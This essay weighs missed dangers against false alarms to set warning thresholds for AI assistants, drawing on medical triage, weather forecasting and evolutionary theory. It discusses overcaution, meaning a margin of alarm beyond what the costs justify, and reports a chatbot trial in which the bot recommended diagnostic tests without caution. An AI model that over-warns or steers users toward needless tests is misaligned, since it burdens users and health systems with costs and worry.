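# Should an AI assistant err toward alarm when a missed danger costs more than a false one?

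## Misses, false alarms and the probability at which a warning pays

People ask AI assistants about possible dangers, such as a symptom, a clause in a lease or a text message that seems to come from the bank. The details they give seldom settle the question, so the assistant has to decide how strongly to warn without knowing whether the danger is real. Weather forecasters and doctors have long faced the same choice, and the theory they developed for it rests on one short formula. The formula uses the harm done by a missed danger and by a false alarm to calculate the probability of danger at which a warning begins to do more good than harm.

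A user writes, the evening after a long flight, that her left calf is sore and slightly swollen, and asks whether she should worry. Most sore calves come from strained muscles, but a few come from blood clots in a deep vein, which can break loose and lodge in the lungs. If the assistant tells her to rest the leg and she has a clot, the answer is a miss, or false negative, because the danger was real and the assistant gave no warning or too weak a one. If it sends her to the emergency department and the scan shows a pulled muscle, the answer is a false alarm, or false positive. The false alarm takes up her evening and perhaps leaves her with a bill, while the miss could kill her. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, so 10:1 means a miss is ten times as bad.

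### How to measure an adviser's errors

One answer is little evidence of how good an adviser is, so the standard measures are calculated over many. The detection rate is the share of real dangers that the adviser warns about. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it warns anyway. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is real, and it depends on who is asking. These three rates determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are justified. When dangers are rare, this value can be low even for a good adviser, because false alarms in a small fraction of the many harmless cases can outnumber the warnings about real dangers.

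Forecasters also use a "false-alarm ratio", the share of warnings that prove false, which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, point out that a forecaster can get a perfect detection rate by always warning and a perfect false-alarm ratio by never warning, so in general these two figures can't show which of two warning systems is better. Setting targets for them can also encourage bad warnings. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology wanted its fire-weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events each year, with at most 40% of warnings false. A forecaster who neared the end of the year above the detection target but with too many false alarms would do best to warn only when an event was almost certain, although nobody would choose that rule to protect the public. Choosing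 a good rule requires a separate judgement of how serious each kind of error is.

An adviser that works with probabilities can set its threshold for warning at any level. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms. The detection rate and false-alarm rate at each threshold form the adviser's trade-off curve, which statisticians call the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from never warning, where both rates are zero, to always warning, where both are 100%. The adviser can move along the curve just by changing its threshold, but it needs a better understanding of the subject to lift the whole curve, detecting more dangers at the same false-alarm rate.

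An adviser is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the cases to which it gives 10% proves dangerous. An adviser can rank cases correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for instance by stating 40% where the truth is 10% and 80% where it is 30%. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they tested language models on written medical cases. The models ranked emergencies above other cases very well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, but most of them stated poorly calibrated probabilities. This matters for what follows because the formula assumes the stated probability is accurate.

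### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the user has said. Write c_FP for the cost of a false alarm and c_FN for the cost of a miss, and let correct answers cost nothing. A warning is a mistake only if the danger is absent, which has probability 1 − p:

expected cost of warning = (1 − p) × c_FP

Silence is a mistake only if the danger is real:

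expected cost of silence = p × c_FN

Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × c_FP is smaller than p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

**warn when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)**

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the costs. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + R). That is one half when the costs are equal, 1/11 (about 9%) at a ratio of 10:1, and about 1% at 100:1. Suppose the ratio is 10:1 and the woman with the sore calf has a 5% chance of a clot. Counting one false alarm as 1, the expected cost is 0.5 for silence and 0.95 for a warning, so the assistant should not send her to hospital. At a 20% chance, the expected costs are 2 and 0.8, so it should. The base rate is not a separate term in the formula because p already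 reflects it. The same symptoms make a clot more likely in a group where clots are common.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the weather forecasters' version of the rule to work by Ångström in 1922. Protection costs C whether or not the storm comes, an unprotected user loses L if it does, and the user should act when the probability of a storm exceeds C/L. This is the same threshold, because a false alarm costs C more than doing nothing would have, and a miss costs L − C more than protection would have. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975, to guide treatment when a diagnosis is uncertain, and extended it in 1980. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated it for machine learning in general form, for any program that sorts cases into two classes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026),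 in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use it to test whether language models act on their own stated probabilities.

The 1975 model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists them, including that the patient has one particular illness or none and that an effective treatment for it exists. These assumptions do not always hold, since a sore calf can have several causes and some dangers have no remedy.

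### What a miss costs

The loss from a miss is the harm that a heeded warning would have prevented, which is usually less than the total harm from the danger. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines benefit and harm in medicine in a similar way. The benefit of treatment is how much better a sick patient fares with it than without it, and the harm is how much worse a healthy patient fares with it than without it. The threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/harm).

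Suppose a clot does 100 units of harm if the woman stays at home and 40 if she goes to hospital tonight, while a needless trip does 5. A miss then adds 60 units of harm, so the threshold for warning is 5/(5 + 60), or 7.7%. Using the full 100 would lower the threshold to 4.8% and send people with a 6% risk to hospital, which would do more harm than good on average. The correction can be much larger. If her leg symptoms would have led her to see a doctor by morning anyway, the miss only delays her treatment by one night. If a bank refunds most victims of fraud, the harm from a missed scam message is whatever the customer doesn't get back, plus the trouble of claiming.

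Mistakes of this kind appear in published data. Elkan criticizes the cost table supplied with a well-known set of German loan applications. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal (1 and 0) should be equal. The compiler counted the profit lost by refusing a good customer as a cost, but did not count the profit earned by lending to one as a gain. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same starting point, the user's position before the decision.

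Another error is to count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this can happen when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, because the risk of that event can enter both the probability of disease and the harm of missing it. The same error can occur when a tenant asks about a penalty clause. If p is the chance that the landlord will one day collect the penalty, a miss costs the whole penalty, assuming a warned tenant would have had the clause struck out. If p is only the chance that the clause is legally valid, the penalty has to be multiplied by the chance that the landlord invokes the clause. Either definition of p works if the cost of a miss is calculated to match it.

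### Two assistants compared

Suppose 10,000 people ask about a possible danger that is real for 200 of them, a base rate of 2%. Assistant A warns readily and Assistant B sparingly.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 8% |
| Dangers caught, out of 200 | 190 | 160 |
| Misses | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 9,800 harmless cases | 2,940 | 784 |
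| Share of warnings justified | about 6% | about 17% |

A catches 30 dangers that B misses, and raises 2,156 more false alarms to do it. Dividing the one by the other gives about 72 extra false alarms for each extra danger caught, so A is the better assistant only if a miss costs more than about 72 false alarms. The total bill, counted in false alarms, shows how the ranking turns on the cost ratio:

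| Cost ratio | Assistant A | Assistant B | Never warning | Always warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 3,040 | 1,184 | 2,000 | 9,800 |
| 50:1 | 3,440 | 2,784 | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| 100:1 | 3,940 | 4,784 | 20,000 | 9,800 |

At 10:1, where a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, Assistant A does more harm than an assistant that never warns anyone. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the general condition for a warning system to do less harm than silence. In terms of this ratio, the system's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate must exceed the odds against danger divided by the ratio. The odds against danger here are 49 to 1, so the quotient must exceed 4.9. It is 3.2 for A and 10 for B. Looking at the share of warnings that are justified leads to the same result more directly, since a set of warnings reduces total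 harm only when that share is above the threshold, here 9%. B's share is 17%, so its warnings reduce harm even though five in six are false.

A and B could be a single model with two different warning thresholds. The odds of a warning when the danger is real, divided by the odds of a warning when it is not, are 44 for A and 46 for B, and Stephenson uses curves along which this odds ratio stays constant. On a curve with an odds ratio of 45, the best threshold when a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm would catch about 69% of dangers, with a false-alarm rate just under 5%. When a miss is 100 times as bad, the best threshold would catch about 92%, with a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Neither A nor B uses the best threshold for either case. These calculations treat each warning as a separate event, so they understate the harm of a false alarm if it makes people slower to heed the next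 warning.

### What "erring toward alarm" can mean

A person who wants assistants to err toward alarm may mean only that they should warn even when the probability of danger is low, because missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. That is the threshold rule, and following it is not an error. Elkan describes a bank that rationally refuses a large credit-card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Richardson collects thresholds from studies of people who act on weather forecasts: 2 to 5% for orchardists, 3% for raisin growers, and 12.5% for road crews spreading grit in winter. Each of these groups will often protect itself against weather that never arrives, but would be worse off if it waited until bad weather was more likely than not.

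Adding a margin of caution beyond what the costs justify is a different policy. An assistant that faces a 10:1 cost ratio but warns from 3% upward behaves as though the ratio were 32:1. For a user at 5% risk, this nearly doubles the expected cost, from 0.5 to 0.95 times the cost of a false alarm. Stephenson gives one possible reason to accept this. In his example, a month of daily warnings with a one-in-thirty chance of the event each day, a false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a user who wants to limit the worst monthly totals does best at 23%. However, if ruinous losses hurt people out of proportion to their size, that extra harm should be counted in the cost of a miss, which lowers the threshold explicitly. Any caution added after the costs have been fully counted needs a separate justification.

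A scoring measure can also introduce a margin unnoticed. Taggart and colleagues show that the Gerrity score, a widely used forecasting measure, rewards a forecaster for warning whenever the probability of an event exceeds its base rate. If the event happens less than 1% of the time, warning at a probability of 1% improves the forecaster's expected score, however much false alarms harm the public.

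The remaining sense of "err toward alarm" is overstating the probability, such as telling the woman that a clot is 30% likely, to make sure she goes, when the evidence supports 5%. A low threshold changes only the advice, whereas an overstated probability gives her a false figure to reason with. If she then applies her own sense of how bad a clot would be, she counts the harm twice. Richardson recommends that forecasters publish calibrated probabilities and let each user act at a personal threshold, since costs differ between users. Elkan similarly advises programmers to estimate the probabilities as well as the data allow and bring in the costs only at the decision.

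Language models do not reliably keep their estimate of an event's probability separate from the stakes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues asked six small models for the probability of an event from the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence in a fresh conversation together with the payoffs and a decision to make. The probability should have stayed the same, but when the models had to answer without reasoning first, it shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, after an allowance for random variation between answers. The study did not measure the direction of these shifts, so it is not evidence that high stakes make models exaggerate danger. Further training on examples that held the probability fixed cut the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12.

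### Advice in grades

An assistant usually has more options than warning or staying silent. It can tell the woman to watch the leg, to see a doctor tomorrow, or to call an ambulance. Doctors call advice under-triage when it is less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage when it is more urgent. Each more urgent option has its own threshold, which depends on how much more harm it prevents than the option below it if the danger is real, and how much more burden it imposes if not.

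The earlier figures can be split between two steps. Seeing a doctor tomorrow does 1 unit of harm if there is no clot and prevents 30 if there is, so it is worthwhile when the risk is above 1/31, about 3%. Going to hospital tonight does a further 4 units of harm if there is no clot and prevents a further 30 if there is, so it is worthwhile above 4/34, about 12%. At a 10% risk, the right advice is to see the doctor tomorrow. An assistant that could only choose between hospital and silence would have sent her to hospital, because the threshold for that choice is 7.7%. Some warnings that seem excessive may result from the lack of a middle option.

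Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and otherwise orders a test and acts on the result. For an assistant, the easiest test is often another question, such as whether the other calf is swollen too.

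Thresholds can also vary with the danger. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) imagine a flood service for a riverside town whose residents have said how they weigh misses against false alarms. Water above three metres closes a causeway, and a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, so the service issues a yellow warning at a 50% chance. Above four metres the primary school has to close and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the service issues an orange warning at 25%. Above six metres a third of the town is cut off and a miss is four times as bad, so it issues a red warning at 20%. When more than one warning is justified, the service issues the highest. With a 60% chance of passing three metres, 30% of passing four and 10% of passing six, the town gets an orange warning, even though the river will probably stay below four metres.

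## The case for leaning toward alarm

Supporters of a low warning threshold argue that when people ask whether something is dangerous, missing a real danger usually does far more harm than raising a false alarm. If so, a good assistant will tell many people to check for dangers that turn out not to exist, and those false alarms don't show bad judgement. The most developed version of this argument comes from evolutionary medicine, where researchers use it to explain why healthy bodies so often react to threats that aren't there.

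### The smoke detector principle

Households put up with a smoke detector that sounds for burnt toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety follow the same logic. Each does little harm compared with what it protects against, so natural selection favoured bodies that produce them on slight evidence. Suppose running away from a noise that could be a lion uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. The calculation is the same as in the weather forecasters' cost-loss rule, but with calories instead of money.

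Nesse's conclusion that 99% of such flights will be false alarms holds only for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. In an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse calculates the overall share for several cases, assuming that dangerous cues are stronger on average than harmless ones but that the two overlap. The separation between them is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations.

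| Cost of the danger relative to the defence | Share of cues that are dangerous | Separation | Dangers missed | Harmless cues that trigger the defence | False alarms as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 50% | 2 | 1.4% | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000:1 | 50% | 2 | 0.0004% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000:1 | 10% | 2 | 0.04% | 91% | 89% |
| 1,000:1 | 10% | 4 | 0.07% | 21% | 65% |

Nesse's figures imply that doubling how well the detector separates dangerous cues from harmless ones cuts the share of harmless cues that trigger the defence from 91% to about 21%. He considers this only a small improvement, since 65% of responses are still false. But the drop implies that even at a cost ratio this high, most of the false alarms come from poor information. So an assistant that asks a good follow-up question could spare many people a needless scare without raising its threshold.

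Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extend the reasoning from bodily defences to judgement. They argue that when one kind of error has done more harm than the other throughout a species' history, natural selection favours minds that lean toward the less harmful error, even if they make more errors in total. Designers of fire alarms lean toward false alarms because a missed fire is worse, while scientists lean toward missed discoveries because they usually regard false ones as worse. The theory therefore supports leaning toward alarm only where a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

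Haselton and Buss tested the idea on courtship. They predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because women once suffered greatly if they trusted a man who then left. Among 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated other men's at 3.96. The sexes evidently judge men differently, but neither rating measures how committed men really are. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the theory to a much wider range of biases, including errors about when an approaching object will arrive.

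None of this settles how an assistant should behave, because natural selection rewards reproduction and an assistant should serve its user. Nesse's own practical advice partly favors reducing alarm. In his contribution to *What's Your Law?* (2004), he argues that because so many defensive responses are false alarms, blocking them with drugs can relieve a great deal of suffering, provided doctors can tell when the response is needed. Likewise, an adviser who knows more than the frightened person can often help by calming them down.

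According to McKay and Efferson, the theory's new claim is that people can avoid costly errors by believing a danger is more likely than it is, and not just by acting even when they think it is unlikely. This claim assumes that minds have a limited capacity for accurate beliefs. An assistant that can tell a user "the chance is about 5%, and you should still go tonight" doesn't need the exaggerated belief.

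### Institutions that plan for false alarms

Ambulance crews must decide within minutes whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. According to *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), American trauma systems aim to send no more than 5% of seriously injured patients to ordinary hospitals (under-triage), and accept sending up to 35% of patients with lesser injuries to trauma centres (over-triage). They tolerate more over-triage because it mainly wastes scarce resources, whereas studies link under-triage to more deaths.

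The two limits can be used to estimate a cost ratio between misses and false alarms. Suppose a system exactly meets both limits and has a constant-odds-ratio trade-off curve, the kind Stephenson uses. If 13% of its patients have severe injuries, its threshold is the best one when a miss is about 31 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% do, the ratio is about 90:1. Nobody derived the limits this way, but these ratios show roughly how much weight trauma surgeons say they put on a miss.

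Trauma systems fall well short of the standard in practice. Newgard and colleagues cite a review in which under-triage ranged from 14% to 34% and over-triage from 12% to 31%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* compares the American limit on under-triage with a Dutch one of 10%, and concludes that no trauma system covering all hospitals in its region meets either limit with acceptable over-triage. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario. Of those with severe injuries, 63.5% went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre, while only 12.3% of those with minor injuries went to a trauma centre. Ontario's crews in effect leaned away from alarm, although their rules were meant to make them lean toward it. New criteria in 2015 immediately cut under-triage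 by 15.2%, but it then rose by 2.4% a year.

The size of the accepted error also depends on how one counts it. Ontario's over-triage is 12.3% as a share of patients with minor injuries, but 52.9% as a share of all patients who went straight to a trauma centre. The first figure is a false-alarm rate and the second is a false-alarm ratio, so a limit of 35% means little unless we know which one it restricts. Some individual criteria perform far worse than the average. In *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, 333 patients qualified for a trauma team because of how their accident had happened, and nine of them had severe injuries.

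Stroke and sepsis protocols are based on similar reasoning. Treatment works best early, so hospitals mobilise as soon as they suspect either condition, before a scan or blood culture can confirm it.

At least one AI developer has set itself limits of this kind. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) set acceptable error rates before testing a symptom assistant from the health company Verily on 770 invented cases. Panels of doctors decided the right level of care for each case, and most ties went to the more urgent option.

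| Error | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases under-triaged | below 5% | 6.9% |
| Non-urgent cases under-triaged | below 15% | 18.4% |
| Less serious cases over-triaged | below 30% | 11.0% |

The assistant exceeded both limits on misses, while its false alarms came to little more than a third of what was allowed. A lower threshold might have met all three limits. If the limits had not been fixed in advance, a reader could easily have mistaken the low over-triage rate for a strength.

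### How many false alarms people accept

In a survey published in 2000, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues asked American women how many false-positive mammograms they would accept for each life that screening saves. Relias Media's *Women Are Tolerant About False-Positive Mammography* reports that 63% thought 500 or more was reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The respondents knew that false positives are common, and their median estimate of the chance of having one over ten years was 20%. The 76 women who had already had one, 16% of the sample, were as tolerant as the others, which is some evidence against the idea that people accept false alarms only until they experience one.

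Accepting 500 false alarms per life saved puts the warning threshold at about 0.2%, for a danger that is fatal if missed and harmless if caught, and accepting 10,000 puts it at about 0.01%. There are reasons not to apply such low thresholds directly to an assistant. The sample was slightly wealthier and better educated than the researchers had intended, and answering a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent. A clinic that reports a suspicious shadow on a mammogram can also order the next test to check the alarm, whereas a tenant whom an assistant frightens about a lease has to find and pay a lawyer. The women also disagreed with each other, and more than a third would accept at least twenty times as many false positives as another third or so would consider reasonable.

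### How often to cry wolf

The AI safety researcher Katja Grace makes a similar argument about public warnings on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse for the villagers than turning out for nothing, then stopping one attack justifies up to 99 false alarms. Including the real attack, the villagers would then turn out 100 times, which is as bad as losing the flock.

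Grace condemns the boy in the fable for lying. But people now call honest warnings "crying wolf" too, and she thinks fear of that charge keeps people from mentioning serious but unlikely risks. She would rather record each person's predictions and score the record as a whole.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* shows why one failed warning is poor evidence that the warner is unreliable. The boy calls out a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers run out and find nothing. After a second empty night they stay in bed, and on the third the wolf eats them. If the boy's 5% was accurate, the chance of two empty nights in a row was 90%. The chance of twenty in a row would still be 36%, but for sixty it would be only about 5%, and by then the villagers could fairly doubt him. A reader objected that this defence works only if the boy states his probability, because if he just shouts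 "wolf" whenever the chance reaches 5%, people will tune him out as they do an oversensitive car alarm.

Companies that run assistants can keep such a record more easily than a shepherd can, because their products answer so many questions. They would still need to find out how the cases ended, and few users come back to report that a sore leg was a pulled muscle.

Grace assumes we know how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, but people who ask an assistant about a danger rarely say. Any rule about when to warn implies some weighting of the two, so the assistant can't avoid using one. Supporters of alarm therefore want a declared default that favours safety, as researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon recommend for medical triage. Users can see a declared default and ask for a different one.

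An assistant that can't tell its users apart also has a mathematical reason to set a low default threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a missed danger is 5 times as bad as a false alarm for half the users and 95 times as bad for the other half. If a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, a miss is 50 times as bad on average, so the best common threshold is a 1/51 chance of danger, or about 2%. That is far closer to the 1% that suits the second group than to the 17% that suits the first.

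However, this result depends on which cost varies. Suppose instead that a miss costs everyone 95, while a false alarm costs half of them 1 and the other half 19, perhaps because the second half has no health insurance. The two groups have the same cost ratios as before, but the average false alarm now costs 10, and the best common threshold rises to 9.5%. Uncertainty about the user's circumstances is therefore a reason for more alarm only if it is mostly about how bad a miss would be.

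### When false alarms are not cheap

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a false alarm causes a small, fixed loss, but Nesse gives an example in which small losses add up. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. If the space is worth $5 a day, the town gives up more than $500,000 of parking for each time the hydrant is used. Nesse suggests it might be safer to install parking meters there and give the money to the fire department.

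Some false alarms are also dangerous. Fever helps the body fight infection, but a very high fever can cause seizures, and Nesse shows that when too much of a defence can be catastrophic, the best level is lower than it would otherwise be. An assistant's warning can do similar harm if it frightens someone into stopping a medicine they need. A patient who stops taking a blood thinner for fear of bleeding may have a stroke, so in that case nobody can assume that a false alarm is the less harmful error.

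Each alarm can also change how someone responds to later ones. Nesse describes how animals stop reacting to a cue that repeatedly proves harmless, and how the reverse can happen in people with panic disorder. They respond to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger, which makes the next attack more likely, and some become afraid to leave the house. Repeated warnings could therefore make one user indifferent and another more anxious.

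The threshold formula can include the harm from lost trust. A warning that the user would ignore anyway does little good or harm, so the threshold for it barely changes. The damage comes when a false alarm makes the user less likely to heed a later, justified warning. Suppose a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and each false alarm lowers the chance that the user heeds the next justified warning by one percentage point. Including that lost trust nearly doubles the harm of a false alarm and raises the threshold from 1% to about 2%. A given loss of trust does more harm when the stakes are higher, so the asymmetry that favours alarm also makes credibility more valuable. Evidence from places that rely on alarms suggests that the loss of trust can be substantial.

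### Losses without limit

The threshold, 1/(1 + R), falls toward zero as the cost ratio R rises, so an assistant that considers a terrible enough outcome can justify a warning at any probability above zero. A mild headache might be a bleed in the brain, and an unexpected parcel might be the start of a ruinous identity theft. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fabulous reward tomorrow. However little Pascal believes him, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. Nesse calls the smoke detector principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile, so the objection applies directly to the principle.

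One reply is that the harm of a missed danger should include only what a warning could prevent. Nesse applies the same limit to bodily defences in *What's Your Law?* Suppose a headache has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a cause that the user considers as bad as 100,000 needless trips to hospital. If all of that harm counts, the expected harm equals two trips, so she should go. But if treatment would prevent only a quarter of it, the expected benefit of going equals half a trip, which is less than the burden of the trip itself, so she should stay at home.

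The calculation should also include the risks of the precaution itself, such as a crash on the way to hospital. An assistant that considers the remote catastrophes that could follow from staying silent, but not those that could follow from warning, will always find a reason to warn.

The preventable loss from a danger to one person has a limit, and surveys such as Schwartz's suggest where people set it. Even someone who would accept 10,000 false alarms to save a life has no reason to want a warning when the chance of death is 1 in a million. Dangers to whole populations have no comparable limit, so this reply is weaker for them.

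The other reply is to require evidence specific to the case. The person in Nesse's example runs because of a noise, not because lions exist. American trauma guidelines apply a similar test to each sign that can send a patient to a trauma centre. According to Newgard and colleagues, a new sign must generally be at least twice as common among seriously injured patients as among others (a likelihood ratio of at least 2), or reach a minimum score for telling the two groups apart. A heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure, which was added in the latest revision, occurs in 37% of seriously injured patients and 15% of the rest, a ratio of about 2.5.

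The threshold rule does not strictly require specific evidence. A common enough danger can justify a precaution for everybody, and Nesse points out that sensible people wear a seatbelt even though they will not need it 999 times out of 1,000. But the requirement makes sense for an adviser who cannot reliably estimate tiny probabilities. At a cost ratio of 1,000:1, the right advice changes at a probability of about 0.1%, and the language models that Yamin and colleagues tested were often poorly calibrated even at much higher probabilities. A specific sign at least gives the assistant a reason to treat this headache differently from others.

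## The case for restraint

Someone can accept the threshold formula and still want assistants to warn less often. Advocates of restraint argue that those who favor alarm underestimate the harm of a false one. A user who heeds a needless warning may pay for a hospital visit, undergo further tests and keep worrying after a doctor has ruled the danger out. Her visit also makes other patients wait longer. These harms occur even if users trust every warning, so this objection is separate from alarm fatigue.

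### What a heeded false alarm costs

Americans with private insurance paid an average of $646 out of pocket for an emergency visit in 2019, according to KFF's *Emergency Department Visits Exceed Affordability Threshold For Many Consumers With Private Insurance*. MDedge reports that a quarter of visits cost the patient more than $907 and another quarter less than $128, and that over a third of American adults can't meet a $400 medical expense without borrowing. An assistant that warns whenever the risk is at least 1% accepts up to 99 needless visits for each danger it catches. At the average price, those visits cost patients about $64,000, not counting what insurers pay. That is a low price for saving a life but a very high one for shortening a mild infection by a few days.

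Alarms also lead to tests. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The researchers offered a chatbot to about half the patients who had booked online with 117 of the hospital's doctors, and compared 11,666 visits. The offer raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, against an average of 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and among users the estimated rise was 16 points. Patients mentioned testing in fewer than 9% of their messages, but the chatbot brought it up in 58% of its replies and nearly always recommended it without caution. Its advice on medicines was much more cautious, and prescriptions fell by 4.6 points, so total spending did not change significantly.

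The trial doesn't show how many of the extra tests were needless. Patients with access to the chatbot returned slightly less often within two weeks, so some of the tests may have helped. But the chatbot's leaning changed what doctors did even though these patients had all already decided to see one.

Some follow-up procedures are dangerous. Suppose the follow-up to an alarm kills one person in 1,000. At 500 false alarms per life saved, a rate most women in the mammography survey accepted, the follow-up would kill one person for every two saved. At 10,000, it would kill ten for every one saved. Most tests are far safer than this, but the risk of the follow-up always sets a minimum for the warning threshold. In this example, no warning is worthwhile below a 0.1% chance of death, however much people fear the disease.

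Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have troubled the patient, such as a tumour that grows so slowly that she would have died of something else first. A tally of misses and false alarms leaves out this harm, because the disease is there and the warning looks justified. The patient then has treatment that can only hurt her, while the adviser's positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that prove correct, goes up. *Tackling the GP workload crisis* (2026), from Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, calls for better public information about which tests and screening are appropriate, partly because of overdiagnosis.

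Evidence on lasting worry comes mainly from breast screening, where researchers can follow women for years after a false positive. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites British research in which distress about breast cancer lasted up to three years and seemed to depend on how invasive the follow-up was. An American study found only a brief rise in anxiety, but it measured general anxiety with six questions, whereas the European studies asked about the effects of screening.

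Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) followed 272 women in Denmark for three years after doctors had ruled out cancer (*Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*). The psychosocial harm faded with time. Women who got the all-clear at their first recall visit did not fare significantly better than those who waited longer, some of them over four months. The study was small and could have missed a moderate difference, but quick reassurance may not undo the fright. A warning about a sore calf, which a scan can settle the same evening, probably does less harm than a letter about possible cancer.

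A false positive may also keep women away from later screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings. After a correct all-clear, 77% of women returned for their next screening, compared with 61% after a false positive that led to an early repeat scan and 56% after two false positives in a row. Other data show a fall of only 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, women in the mammography survey who remained tolerant after a false positive may have been less likely to return for screening than their answers suggested.

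### One threshold for millions of people

An assistant applies much the same threshold to everyone who uses it, whereas an overcautious doctor alarms only her own patients, and a calmer colleague may offset her caution. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran 40 emergency cases through two triage tools built on language models, 20 times each. On average, about 95% of the runs for a case gave the same recommendation.

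More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI figures cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (2026). If one in 1,000 of them made a needless emergency visit, that would add 300,000 visits a week worldwide. American emergency departments handle about 3 million a week. Competition between assistants may not even out the errors. Chen and colleagues sent their patients' opening messages to six other widely used models, and every one recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of the replies that mentioned them. A developer that sets a threshold for alarm is therefore making something close to public health policy, but patients and hospitals pay for the extra visits.

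Crowding makes each false alarm more harmful as the number of alarms grows. Suppose 1,400 people in a city ask an assistant about a symptom each day. Of these, 100 have a 20% chance of a dangerous illness, 100 have an 8% chance, 200 have a 3% chance and 1,000 have a 0.5% chance. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a needless visit to an empty emergency department, the assistant should send people there when their chance of dangerous illness is above 2%, which includes the first three groups.

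But each visitor also makes others wait. Suppose a needless visit to an empty department causes 1 unit of harm, and the 100th visitor of the day causes 1 more by delaying others, the 200th causes 2 more and the 400th causes 4 more.

| Groups sent to hospital | Visits | False alarms | Misses | Harm before delays | Harm from delays | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk | 100 | 80 | 19 | 1,011 | 50 | 1,061 |
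| 20% and 8% | 200 | 172 | 11 | 711 | 200 | 911 |
| 20%, 8% and 3% | 400 | 366 | 5 | 611 | 800 | 1,411 |

Sending all three groups does the least harm if there are no delays, but with delays it is best to send only two. Let k be the harm from the delay that one more visitor causes. She causes it whether or not she is ill, so the expected harm from a warning is (1 − p) + k, while the expected harm from silence is still 49p. Warning is therefore less harmful when p > (1 + k)/50. At 200 visits a day, k is 2 and the threshold is 6%, three times the threshold without delays.

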